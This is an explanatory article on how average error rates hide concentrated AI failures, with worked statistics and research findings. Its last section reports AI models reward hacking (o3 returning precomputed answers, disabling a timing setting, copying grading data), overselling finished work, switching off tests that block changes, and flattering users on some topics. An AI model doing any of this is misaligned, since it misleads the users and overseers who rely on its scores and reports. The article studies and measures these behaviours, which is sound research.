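# Heavy-tailed failures and what average error rates hide in AI evaluation

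## What does an average error rate measure, and what does it leave out?

An AI system's average error rate is the share of its outputs on a set of test cases that count as failures. Developers usually report it as accuracy, so a 1% error rate appears as 99% accuracy. It is the standard summary of a system's reliability, but two systems with the same average can fail in very different ways. One may make occasional errors on any subject, while another may be reliable on almost everything but fail nearly every time on one narrow topic. Researchers often call the second pattern "heavy-tailed", a statistical term they use with varying strictness. How much the pattern matters depends on who uses the system, for what, and how much harm a single failure can do.

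### From a count of failures to a probability for each input

A test set is a list of prompts and a rule for judging the replies, or outputs. A language model, the kind of AI that writes text, picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good output on one try and a bad one on the next. A failure is an output that breaks the rule, such as a wrong sum or instructions for making a poison. Judges can make mistakes when applying the rule. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, compared their automated judge of unsafe replies with a human's labels on 200 outputs, and the two agreed on 80%.

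Each input behind an average error rate has its own failure probability, written p(x) for a prompt x. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the chance that one sampled output to a given query shows a given behaviour, and p(x) is that chance when the behaviour is a failure. A p(x) of 0.02 means about two failures in every hundred fresh tries at the same prompt. p(x) also depends on the model, its settings and the judge.

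The average error rate one should expect is then a weighted mean of these probabilities:

average error rate = Σ D(x) · p(x), summed over all prompts x

D(x) is the share of prompt x in the mix. If D is the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs in real use, the formula gives the rate at which users encounter failures. If D is the test set, with every case counted equally, it gives the rate that a benchmark (a published test set with its scoring rule) estimates. The two rates agree when the mixes match, but benchmark builders seldom arrange for that. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used any random sampling to choose their items, and 7.0% used it alone. Even those sampled from a range of tasks the builders had defined, which need not resemble what users ask.

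### Two systems that both score 99%

Suppose System A fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while System B always fails on 1% of prompts, all about one subject such as Portuguese inheritance law, and never fails on the rest. Both have an average error rate of 1%.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Two independent attempts at a prompt both fail | 0.01% | 1% |
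| At least two of three attempts fail | 0.03% | 1% |
| At least one failure in 100 prompts drawn from the whole mix | 63% | 63% |
| At least one failure in 100 prompts on a single subject | 63% | 0% or 100% |

A second attempt helps System A but not System B. If a prompt has failure probability p and the attempts are independent, k attempts all fail with probability p^k. Two attempts therefore reduce System A's failure rate to 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. System B's rate stays at 0.01 because its bad prompts have p = 1 and fail every time. In general, the failure rate after two attempts is the mean of p(x)² across prompts, which equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of p(x). Squaring the average alone underestimates the failure rate after a retry by exactly the variance, which is 0 for System A and 0.0099 for System B.

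A retry helps only if somebody notices the first failure. Majority voting avoids this problem for questions with a single right answer, because the system answers several times and the most common answer is used. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used voting on school mathematics problems and found that including more answers in each vote filtered out random errors. The remaining errors occurred repeatedly on particular inputs.

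Someone who sends 100 varied prompts to System A has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of seeing at least one failure. The chance would be the same for System B if the prompts were drawn at random from everything anyone asks, since each would have a 1% chance of being about the subject B fails on. But people don't ask questions at random, so a physicist can use System B for years without trouble while a lawyer who handles Portuguese estates gets only wrong answers. If every user kept to one subject, 99% of B's users would never see a failure.

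B's average also depends on the mix of prompts. If the bad subject grows from 1% of use to 5%, B's error rate rises to 5%, while A's stays at 1% under any mix.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw the same contrast for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a database. They point out that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails equally often at random. Following practice in aviation and nuclear power, they prefer the predictable agent because operators can anticipate its failures. That favours B, provided that someone has found the subject it fails on and can keep such prompts away from it. If nobody has, B looks worse, because a user who asks twice gets the same wrong answer twice and may well take the agreement as confirmation.

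### Why benchmarks report the mean anyway

An average error rate is easy to compute. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks scored at least some outputs by exact match, which a program can do by comparing the reply with a stored answer. Averages also make models easy to rank, since each model gets one number. Their error bars are simple too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible questions. If the n questions are independent and each has one pass-or-fail answer, the standard error of an error rate e is then √(e(1 − e)/n). For an error rate of 1% on 1,000 prompts, that is about 0.3 percentage points. An average with this error bar is enough for some decisions, but only 16.0% of the reviewed benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

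The formula gives Systems A and B the same error bar. Miller splits the variance of a score into a part between questions, because some are harder than others, and a part within questions, because the model may answer the same question differently each time. The total variance is 0.0099 for both systems, but all of it is within questions for A and between questions for B. With one output per prompt, an evaluator can't separate the two parts, and 1,000 prompts will yield about ten failures from either system. The score gives the evaluator no reason to look for a pattern in those failures, though someone who read them might notice that B's were all about inheritance law.

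Repeated answers distinguish the systems. If the evaluator samples each question K times and averages the results, A's variance shrinks to 0.0099/K and B's stays the same. But someone who only wants a precise mean has little reason to spend money on repeats, because new questions reduce both parts of the variance and repeats reduce only one.

Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, also affects how errors are spread across questions. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely word. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, chances above one half become 1 and those below become 0. The average stays at one half, but the variance between questions triples. An evaluator who sets the temperature to zero to get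 tidier results has in effect turned something like System A into something like System B.

### Where real systems lie between the two

A real model is unlikely to match either extreme. In February 2026, NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the US standards agency's publication on evaluation statistics, described a group of language models with an average score of roughly 83% on each of two tasks, reading small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent on any single question but varied more from question to question, so that task leans towards System B and the logic task towards System A.

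Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, through the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B, first with five outputs per prompt and then, separately, with 150. The share of unsafe outputs barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe output doubled, from 771 (14%) to 1,554 (27%). If every prompt had carried the same 7.5% risk, as in System A, about 32% of prompts would have had an unsafe output with five tries and practically all of them with 150. If the risk had been all or nothing, as in System B, 7.5% of prompts would have had one in both runs. Qwen falls between the two systems. The 27% is probably somewhat high, because with 150 outputs per prompt even an occasional false alarm from the judge adds prompts to the count.

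In practice, second attempts are far from independent of the first. *MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that process mortgage applications, poses each question with two different sets of documents. Depending on the model, an error on one version was between 3.0 and 10.7 times as likely after an error on the other as after a success. Independent errors would give a ratio of 1. *MortarBench* attributes the great majority of errors to false beliefs that the models hold consistently, but the ratio alone doesn't show this. A model that had a random, even chance of being right on a tenth of the questions and was always right on the others would have a ratio of 19 without holding any false beliefs. A high ratio does show that p(x) differs greatly between questions, which is enough to invalidate a calculation that treats the second attempt as independent.

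However, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often solved a task in some runs and failed it in others. They ran each task five times on 15 models, with the temperature set to zero wherever the model allowed it, so some of System A's randomness remains even when evaluators try to remove it.

### Three things that people call "the tail"

System B's failures are heavy-tailed in one sense of the term, because failure probabilities are very unequal between inputs and a few prompts are far more likely to cause failures than the rest. This sense describes where failures happen, and every failure might be equally mild.

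An error rate also leaves out how severe each failure is. It counts garbling the format of a date and deleting a customer's files as one failure each. If 999 failures cost a dollar each and one costs a million dollars, the average cost is about $1,001, and that single failure accounts for 99.9% of the total. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, a section of an online textbook on AI safety, warns that rare extreme events can dominate the expected impact of a risk in this way. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would make an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% of the time look fine.

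People also use "tail" for events too rare to turn up in a test. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues note, while widely used models answer billions a day. Suppose a failure has a one in 100,000 chance of occurring on every prompt. A test of 1,000 prompts is so small that it will miss the failure 99 times in 100, but a million queries in use will produce about ten failures. Such failures are spread evenly across prompts and needn't be severe.

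"Heavy tail" has a strict meaning that fits some of these cases better than others. In *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart remark that five people from different fields may give five different definitions. They define the term by comparison with the exponential distribution, in which each further step of a given size cuts the chance of a still larger value by the same factor. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, far enough out, its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential, no matter how slowly that exponential falls. For an exponential with a mean of 1, the chance of exceeding 10 is about one in 22,000, and of exceeding 20 about one in 485 million. For a common heavy-tailed distribution, a Pareto with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 2, the same chances are one in 100 and one in 400.

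A probability cannot exceed 1, so p(x) cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, however unevenly failures are spread across prompts. System B has all of its failures in 1% of prompts, and its p(x) still takes only the values 0 and 1. The term is often used more loosely, however. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) calls a model's success probabilities across problems heavy-tailed, meaning that a small fraction of problems have extremely low success probabilities, whose distribution follows a power law near zero. The strict definition can apply to a different quantity, the average number of attempts needed to solve a problem once, which is 1 divided by its success probability. This number has no upper limit, and it is heavy-tailed in the strict sense if the success probabilities follow that power law.

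The term "heavy-tailed" applies more naturally to severity, since money lost or records deleted have no obvious upper limit. But Rabanser and colleagues grade violations as 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and scores on any scale with a maximum have a light tail, however large the harms were. Calling severity heavy-tailed requires a measure with no maximum and an estimate of how fast the tail thins, which statisticians express as a tail index. Nair and colleagues advise caution with such estimates, because researchers once reported heavy tails in the structure of the internet and the power grid, and later work refuted both claims.

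## Do a model's errors fall on a small share of inputs?

The most direct evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who took nine word problems from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths questions, and turned each into a template with blanks for names, objects and numbers. They filled the blanks to make about 100,000 variants per template, all with the same steps to the answer. A formula gives the correct answer to each variant, so mistakes in the answer key are unlikely. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered every variant 16 to 40 times, and votes drawn from those answers decided the result. A variant counted as a failure if the most common answer was wrong or tied.

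### One number behind most of the failures

In one template, somebody makes coffee with sugar and water in a given ratio, and the model must work out how much sugar was used. In 86% of Qwen's failures, the water side of the ratio was 1. It could be any whole number from 1 to 15, so if the failures were spread evenly, only 6.7% would have had a 1 there. In a template about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures involved the fraction 2/7, one of 31 possible fractions. In a template about harvesting fruit, 81% of Gemini's failures involved a field of size 35, one of nine possible sizes.

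Each model repeats the same mistake in its working. Qwen converts the cup of water into 16 teaspoons, which the problem doesn't ask for. The gpt-oss model calculates two sevenths of 84 as 12, which is one seventh. Gemini gets 35 × 43 wrong.

To measure concentration across all the blanks, Kim and colleagues use the total variation distance between the failures and an even spread:

distance = ½ Σ |f(v) − 1/m|, summed over the m possible values of a blank

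Here f(v) is the share of failures in which the blank holds the value v. The distance is the share of failures that would have to move to other values to make the spread even. For the water blank, with 86% of failures on one value and the rest spread evenly across the others, the distance is about 0.79. It is 0 when all failures are spread evenly and reaches its maximum, 1 − 1/m, when they all have the same value.

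Seventeen pairs of model and template had enough failures to analyse. Across these pairs, the largest distance for any blank ranged from 0.208 to 0.983, with a median of 0.867. Kim and colleagues write that most of these distances reach 0.9, but only six of the 17 do. The failures were concentrated on particular numbers, while names, drinks and places made almost no difference.

Gemini's results on the fruit template are the extreme case. With 24 votes, the distances for two of the template's blanks were 0.983 and 0.889, the highest possible for blanks with 60 and nine values. Practically every remaining failure therefore had the same two numbers, 35 and 43, which appear together in one variant out of 540. The model didn't always fail on that pair, since its failure rate on the whole template with 16 votes was 0.095%, equal to about half of the variants containing the pair.

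### Why voting sharpens the pattern

Voting pushes each input's failure probability towards 0 or 1. If a model's wrong answers to a prompt all agree, a prompt that fails 20% of the time on a single try fails a 15-answer vote 0.4% of the time, while one that fails 80% of the time fails the vote 99.6% of the time. On the coffee template, going from 4 votes to 16 cut Qwen's failure rate from 0.295% to 0.020% and raised the largest distance from 0.752 to 0.939.

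So the 81% to 86% figures describe the failures that remain after a vote. A person who asks only once also sees random errors, so the errors they see are less concentrated.

### How far the arithmetic result reaches

All three models are small and well behind the best current ones, so the result may not carry over to larger models. Ten of the 27 possible pairs of model and template are also missing, because the models had no failures on them once the vote included eight answers. Those are the pairs where the models are most reliable. Kim and colleagues expect more testing to show the same patterns there, but they haven't done it.

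The inputs are also synthetic, and each value that fills a blank is equally common. People presumably ask about 1/2 more often than about 2/7, so a hot spot at 2/7 could matter less in use than in the experiment, and one at a common number could matter more.

Most of the failures come from a few kinds of problem, and within those they are spread more widely. If every template were equally common, two of the nine, one about dice and one about popcorn, would account for about 89% of Qwen's failures with 16 votes. The largest distances within those two are only 0.538 and 0.339. The popcorn template would account for about 85% of Gemini's failures, and Gemini's failures are most diffuse there, with a distance of 0.208. The single-number cases come from templates on which the models almost never fail. Kim and colleagues note the same link between high error rates and diffuse errors, and warn that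 their method of steering tests towards likely failures gains little when errors are diffuse.

### What thousands of attempts at the same problem show

A second line of evidence comes from letting a model try each benchmark problem many times. If one attempt succeeds with probability s = 1 − p(x), the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − s)^k, which falls exponentially with k. With s = 0.1, that chance is 35% after 10 attempts and 0.003% after 100.

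The average failure rate over a whole benchmark can fall far more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed existing data in which Pythia models, a family of open language models, had made 10,000 attempts at each of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. They tracked the negative logarithm of the average success rate after k attempts, which is close to the average failure rate once failures are few. It followed a power law, a·k^(−b), with b between 0.19 for the smallest model and 0.37 for the largest. Halving this quantity takes 6.5 times as many attempts for the largest model and about 36 times as many for the smallest.

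Their theorem explains how exponential curves can average out to a power law. Let f(s) be the density of success probabilities across problems, that is, how thickly the problems are packed around each value of s. If, for some constant C,

f(s) ≈ C · s^(b−1) as s approaches 0,

then

average failure rate after k attempts ≈ C · Γ(b) · k^(−b) for large k,

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. Under mild conditions the converse holds as well, so a power law in k requires a density of this form, which mathematicians describe as polynomial weight near zero.

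After k attempts, the model has almost certainly solved any problem whose s is much larger than 1/k, so most of the unsolved problems have s below about 1/k. Under this density, the share of the benchmark with s that low is proportional to k^(−b), and the failure rate falls in proportion to that share.

A Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, makes this concrete. If s follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, the average failure rate after k attempts is exactly

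Γ(α+β) · Γ(β+k) / (Γ(β) · Γ(α+β+k)),

which for large k approaches Γ(α+β)/Γ(β) · k^(−α). Take α = ½ and β = 1. The average success rate on a first attempt is then one third, and the failure rate approaches 0.886/√k. The table compares this benchmark with one on which every problem has a success probability of exactly one third.

| Attempts per problem | Still unsolved if every s is 1/3 | Still unsolved if s follows Beta(½, 1) |
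|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 27.0% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 2.8% |

The two benchmarks look identical after one attempt. In the second, 3.2% of the problems have a success probability below one in a thousand, and these make up most of the problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts.

A spread of difficulty isn't enough to produce a power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) restates the theorem with a contrasting case, in which the density near zero is no more than C·exp(−c/s^α) for positive constants c and α. Very hard problems are then so rare that the failure rate falls faster than any power of k. Schaeffer and colleagues also mention one model, Llama 3 8B, whose resistance to repeated attempts to extract harmful answers fell faster than any power law.

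Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, derive the same power law and point out that if its exponent is below 1, as it commonly is, the average number of attempts needed to solve a problem is infinite. A real benchmark has finitely many problems, so its average is finite unless some problem is impossible, but the few hardest problems account for most of it. A program that keeps trying each problem until it succeeds will eventually use most of its budget on one of these. Meir and colleagues prove that it solves more problems with the same budget if it tries every problem once before retrying the failures.

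### How much of the tail anyone can see

The theorem concerns success probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, which a finite number of attempts can't measure. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that if an evaluator knows only how many of n attempts succeeded on each problem, the counts generally don't determine the failure rate after more than n attempts, no matter how many problems are tested. They construct two distributions of difficulty that give identical counts at 64 attempts per problem, although the failure rate after k attempts follows a power law, 1/(k+1), under one and eventually falls exponentially under the other.

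They then used data with 10,000 attempts per problem to see how much an evaluator with only 16 attempts per problem would miss. The 16-attempt counts were consistent with a range of failure rates after 1,000 attempts. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest rate in that range was 1.5 times the lowest in one case and more than 2,600 times the lowest in another.

In the full data, the hardest problems also look different from one benchmark to another. On 127 GSM8K problems, a single problem accounted for all the failure expected after 1,000 attempts. The model had solved it 13 times in 10,000, and every other problem more than 20% of the time. One difficult problem isn't enough to produce a power law. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the model never solved 87 of 140 problems in 10,000 attempts, which isn't enough to tell whether its chance of solving each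 one is tiny or zero. If some are impossible for the model, the failure rate will level off and stop following a power law. *Tests as Prompt* (2025), a benchmark for writing code from tests, found a similar pattern with far fewer attempts. Over 160 solutions from a range of models, most tasks had low failure rates, while a small cluster had extremely high ones and some had no correct solution at all.

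Some problems that models "never solve" may have a wrong answer key, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong every time. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up samples from fifteen older benchmarks by inspecting every question that at least one leading model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the apparent failures came from bad questions or labels. Anyone who finds failures concentrated in a few questions should therefore read those questions first.

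Schaeffer and colleagues offer two guesses about why the power law appears. Benchmark builders may choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty, and researchers may be more likely to write up a neat power law than a messy curve. If they are right, the exponent partly reflects how people build benchmarks and report results, and it could be quite different on the questions users ask.

The power law shows that, on some benchmarks, a good part of the problems that remain unsolved are ones the model almost never solves. It can't show whether those problems have anything in common. The formula uses only the list of success probabilities, so shuffling them at random among the problems would give the same curve.

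### Finding groups that people can recognise

Some groups of failures are easy to describe. After their clean-up, Vendrow and colleagues found that several leading models of early 2025 named the first of two events more than 85% of the time when asked which came second. These models were much stronger than those in the arithmetic experiment, so narrow and consistent failures aren't limited to small models. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), a program learned simple text filters that block common mistakes in MLIR, a language that compilers use internally. One filter, which blocks three operations that MLIR doesn't support, accounted for 35.0% of all filter activations for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. For a larger Qwen model, the share of programs that compiled rose from 27.5% to 71.0% with the learned filters.

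Broader groups give weaker results. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) judge a group by its coverage, which is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group, and its error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. An error ratio of 0.5 means that one answer in three is wrong. They used both measures because a group such as "complex problem solving" can cover most of the errors and still be useless as a warning if the model usually gets such problems right.

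They applied this to 4,900 maths problems sorted under 49 school standards, each describing a skill. GPT-4o had an error ratio of at least 0.5 on one standard, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. The older GPT-3.5-turbo had five such standards, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. If errors were spread evenly, one standard would account for about 2% and five for about 10%. Errors therefore cluster by skill, but nearly nine tenths of GPT-4o's errors were outside that one standard. Stringham and colleagues dropped a standard with 0% accuracy from these figures as an outlier. It may be the closest thing in their data to System B's inheritance law, although a fault in the scoring can also produce a score of exactly zero.

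People had sorted the problems into those groups by skill beforehand. Stringham and colleagues also tested whether automatic methods could find the same groups. Another model rated each match from 1 to 5, and descriptions that scored 3 often missed something important. The simplest method, which showed GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, averaged between 2.9 and 4.5 depending on the model and dataset. An earlier method, which clusters questions by the similarity of their text, scored between 2.4 and 3.3.

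Imperfect descriptions can still help people predict when a model will be wrong. In a small study using descriptions from the clustering method, 18 of 20 participants became better at this. But they became worse on some subjects, apparently because they applied descriptions to questions the descriptions didn't fit. On moral scenarios, for instance, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%.

*EvalTree* (2025) groups test questions by the skill they require. It has a language model name each question's skill, arranges the skills in a tree, and scores the evaluated model on every branch. This can reveal a weak skill within a subject where the model does well overall, but only if its errors cluster in particular skills that the language model named.

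*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) suggests that a model's errors often don't fall on a small share of inputs. Saban, who works at the evaluation company Patronus AI, took 1,253 tasks from six benchmarks on which at least one leading model had failed, and grouped them mainly by which of 18 models failed each one. This gave 25 groups and left 3.0% of the tasks unassigned, while grouping by the meaning of the text alone left 45.2% unassigned. Most of the 25 groups mixed tasks from different benchmarks, such as general-knowledge questions with programming exercises. Saban also used the results of the most similar model to predict which groups a left-out model would do badly on. These predictions scored 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

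The groups are not very distinct, however, with a separation score of 0.119 on a scale from −1 to 1. More than half of the pass-or-fail entries were missing, and Saban filled them in with averages. Even if the groups are real, a user would need some way of recognising "questions on which these models tend to fail together" to avoid them, whereas questions about inheritance law are recognisable by topic.

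Grouping errors by cause also doesn't help much in deciding which prompts to keep away from the model, because an error such as an omission can happen on any subject. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had a language model diagnose about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets, and sorted them into 17 types. Faulty logic was the most common, followed by leaving out something the question required. They argue that a wrong answer to a question about differential equations may come from misreading it or from a slip in arithmetic, so the topic alone doesn't explain the failure. Knowing the cause therefore helps a developer decide what to fix.

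An older explanation for clusters of errors is that the inputs involve things that are rare in the training data. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues found that language models answered trivia questions more accurately when more of their training documents covered the relevant facts. None of the newer methods above sorts inputs by rarity. Rarity also seems a poor explanation for the juggling template, where gpt-oss did poorly on 2/7 but handled most other fractions, including other sevenths.

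### Errors that look diffuse

Less accurate models seem to fail in more ways. *ProbeLLM* (2026), an automated search for failures, found that the number of failure clusters rose with a model's error rate, with a correlation of 0.864. Some of this increase is expected because a clustering program given more failures has more to divide.

Longer reasoning also makes errors less consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates error that repeats across a model's attempts from error that varies. On two sets of exam-style questions, the varying share of error grew with the length of the model's reasoning, and reasoning length mattered more than model size. On the questions that needed the longest reasoning, larger models had a higher varying share than smaller ones because their repeated error shrank faster than their varying error.

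Random errors of this kind can still be concentrated on certain inputs. Total error also rose with the length of reasoning, so failures were more common on long problems but hard to predict from one attempt to the next. Gemini's results on the popcorn template fit this description. The template requires a chain of several calculations, Gemini failed on it at a higher rate than on any other template, and no single number explained much of that failure rate.

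## Does dishonest behaviour cluster in particular tasks and topics?

Language models cheat on tests, overstate how much work they have finished and flatter their users, and these behaviours cluster in particular tasks and topics, as mistakes do. Models almost never cheat on some tasks but cheat in every run on others. Flattery varies less, but is still a few times more common on some topics than on others.

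Some of this variation comes from the tasks and the testing, and not from the model. For a context c, such as a task or a topic, the rate that evaluators observe is roughly

observed rate in c ≈ o(c) · t(c) · d(c)

Here o(c) is the share of runs that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, t(c) is the share of those opportunities in which it does, and d(c) is the share of that misbehaviour that evaluators detect. The formula ignores false alarms. Only differences in t(c) reflect clustering in the model's own behaviour. Differences in d(c) come only from the testing. Differences in o(c) still matter to users because they change how often users encounter the misbehaviour.

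### Cheating on tasks

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), the research organisation METR described many cases from its tests of OpenAI's o3. In one, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It wrote code that found the correct answer the scoring system had already calculated, returned that answer, and disabled the setting that kept the timing accurate.

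An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, one of METR's task suites. On RE-Bench, another suite, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or above 30%, and o3 hacked in every run of one task. An average over both suites would depend mostly on how many runs came from each. It would be about 3.6% with nine HCAST runs for every RE-Bench run, and about 15% with equal numbers.

METR suggests that o3 may have bypassed the scoring function more often on RE-Bench mainly because it could see the entire function. Seeing it makes it easier to bypass and may also give the model the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR used different scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools.

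METR also searched RE-Bench more thoroughly than HCAST. Staff inspected RE-Bench runs with suspiciously high scores, and when they found hacking in a family of tasks, they read every run in that family. This uncovered far more cases, because many hacking attempts fail and so don't produce high scores. HCAST scores have a ceiling, so a high score isn't a sign of hacking. METR instead had another model flag suspicious HCAST runs, and people reviewed the flagged runs.

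That difference alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. METR tried both methods on a set of RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The high-score method found three hacks and the monitoring model found four, for a total of five distinct hacks. For detection alone to produce a 43-fold gap, the monitor would have to miss about 42 of every 43 hacks on HCAST. Five cases are limited evidence, but they don't suggest a miss rate that high. They do support METR's warning that its counts may be significant underestimates.

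Hacking on a single task can also persist when the prompt changes. METR ran o3 20 times on one RE-Bench task under each of five prompt wordings, some of which told it not to cheat. The hacking rate stayed between 70% and 95% (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). With 20 runs per wording, most of that variation could be chance.

Newer models show similarly high rates on particular tests. In his overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero cites METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. He also cites the software company Cursor, which used a model to audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The auditing model judged that Claude had looked up 63% of the successful solutions instead of working them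 out. Neither figure is strong evidence of how often these models cheat on other tasks.

At the other extreme, the few failures behind a very low average can all come from a single task. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which describes a 35-billion-parameter model for office work, reports an audit of 4,352 runs that confirmed four hacks, an average of 0.09%. All four came from repeated runs of the same task. Four cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but here fixing one task would have removed every confirmed hack.

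Opportunity explains much of these differences. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), no agent hacked in any run on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions, one check flagged most runs, and auditors agreed with most of the flags. Hacking also differed by model. Of the 24 hacks by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 22 involved writing training data from the test questions. GPT models hacked rarely, and in three of their four cases they reran the same recipe with different random seeds and kept the best score.

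Rates still vary when every task offers a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted an optional one in each of its machine learning tasks, so o(c) was the same throughout. Judges classed 57.1% of final solutions as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on tasks where the same entities appeared in the training and test data, and 16.3% on a task whose data held no real pattern to learn. The rates may differ partly because some shortcuts were easier to spot than others.

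### A benchmark on which cheating is spread more evenly

The best evidence against strong clustering comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which tested 13 models on four families of tasks: building data pipelines, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files. One log task required extracting certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte file. In one run, o3 found a file of grading data that the instructions never mentioned and copied the answers from it.

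The exploit rate for o3 ranged from 7.5% on data pipelines to 14.5% on speeding up programs. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that cheated most, rates across the four task families ranged from 12.1% to 15.8%. For both models, the highest rate was at most twice the lowest, compared with 43 times in METR's tests. With only ten instances per family, much of this difference could be chance.

Thaman applied the same fixed rules to the log of every run, so uneven checking can't have produced or hidden a difference between families. When he checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand, he found three false alarms and no missed hacks.

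However, exploit rates are similar across the four families partly because all four follow the same six steps, from reading in data to a final robustness check, and offer similar shortcuts. The rates vary more between steps. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploit rates rose sharply at the fifth step, which in every family is the first one graded by criteria that the agent can't check for itself.

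Difficulty had a similar effect. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks with larger data and tighter limits, but left the shortcuts unchanged. o3's cheating rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which never cheated on the standard versions, reached 1.8% and 1.2%. Either of these two increases could be due to chance, but no model's rate fell and the pooled increase was well beyond chance. Since the shortcuts stayed the same, this is a change in t(c), and an average from easy tasks will understate the rate on hard ones.

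Thaman then closed off many of the shortcuts, for example by hiding the grading data. The exploit rate across all models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed.

### Cheating in real coding sessions

People choose the tasks in test suites, so the rates measured there may not carry over to ordinary work. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026, examines about 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. Some came from the research group's own work, and the rest came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers.

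Transluce looked for overselling and monitor evasion. Overselling means telling the user that work is more complete or better tested than the session record supports. Monitor evasion means weakening a check on the agent's work without permission, for example by switching off a test that blocks a change. A model judged each session and marked a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. A second model then argued against each severe verdict to remove false alarms.

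| Share of sessions | Public sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, any | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, any | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |

The two sets differ in users, projects and probably models, so the gap has no single obvious cause. But it shows how much an average over all 8,600 sessions would depend on where the sessions came from.

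Severe monitor evasion was also concentrated within the public set, where one user accounted for 41 cases, almost half of the total. Transluce attributes this to explicit rules for reviewing code in that user's sessions. Many sessions had no such rules, so there was no required review for the agent to evade. This user's agent may have been no more likely to break a given rule than anyone else's, but had far more rules to break. A rate per session can't distinguish a greater tendency to evade review from more opportunities to do so. A rate per applicable rule could, but Transluce doesn't report one.

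If milder overselling occurs in a third of the public sessions, it is too common to be a tail failure, though it might still happen more often in some kinds of work.

The judge probably missed some cases. Transluce found it hard to catch an agent that leaves out a required step, because this means checking the whole session for the missing step. Transluce also marked a case as severe only if the transcript alone proved it. Both factors lower d(c), especially in sessions where the evidence lies outside the transcript.

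### Sycophancy by topic

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear instead of being accurate or candid. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. These came from a random sample of a million conversations, reduced to about 639,000 by keeping unique users. An automated grader judged 9% of the guidance conversations to be sycophantic, but the rate was 25% for those about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

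Spirituality had the highest rate, but relationships had the most cases. The number of cases depends on volume as well as rate:

topic's share of all cases = topic's share of conversations × topic's rate ÷ overall rate

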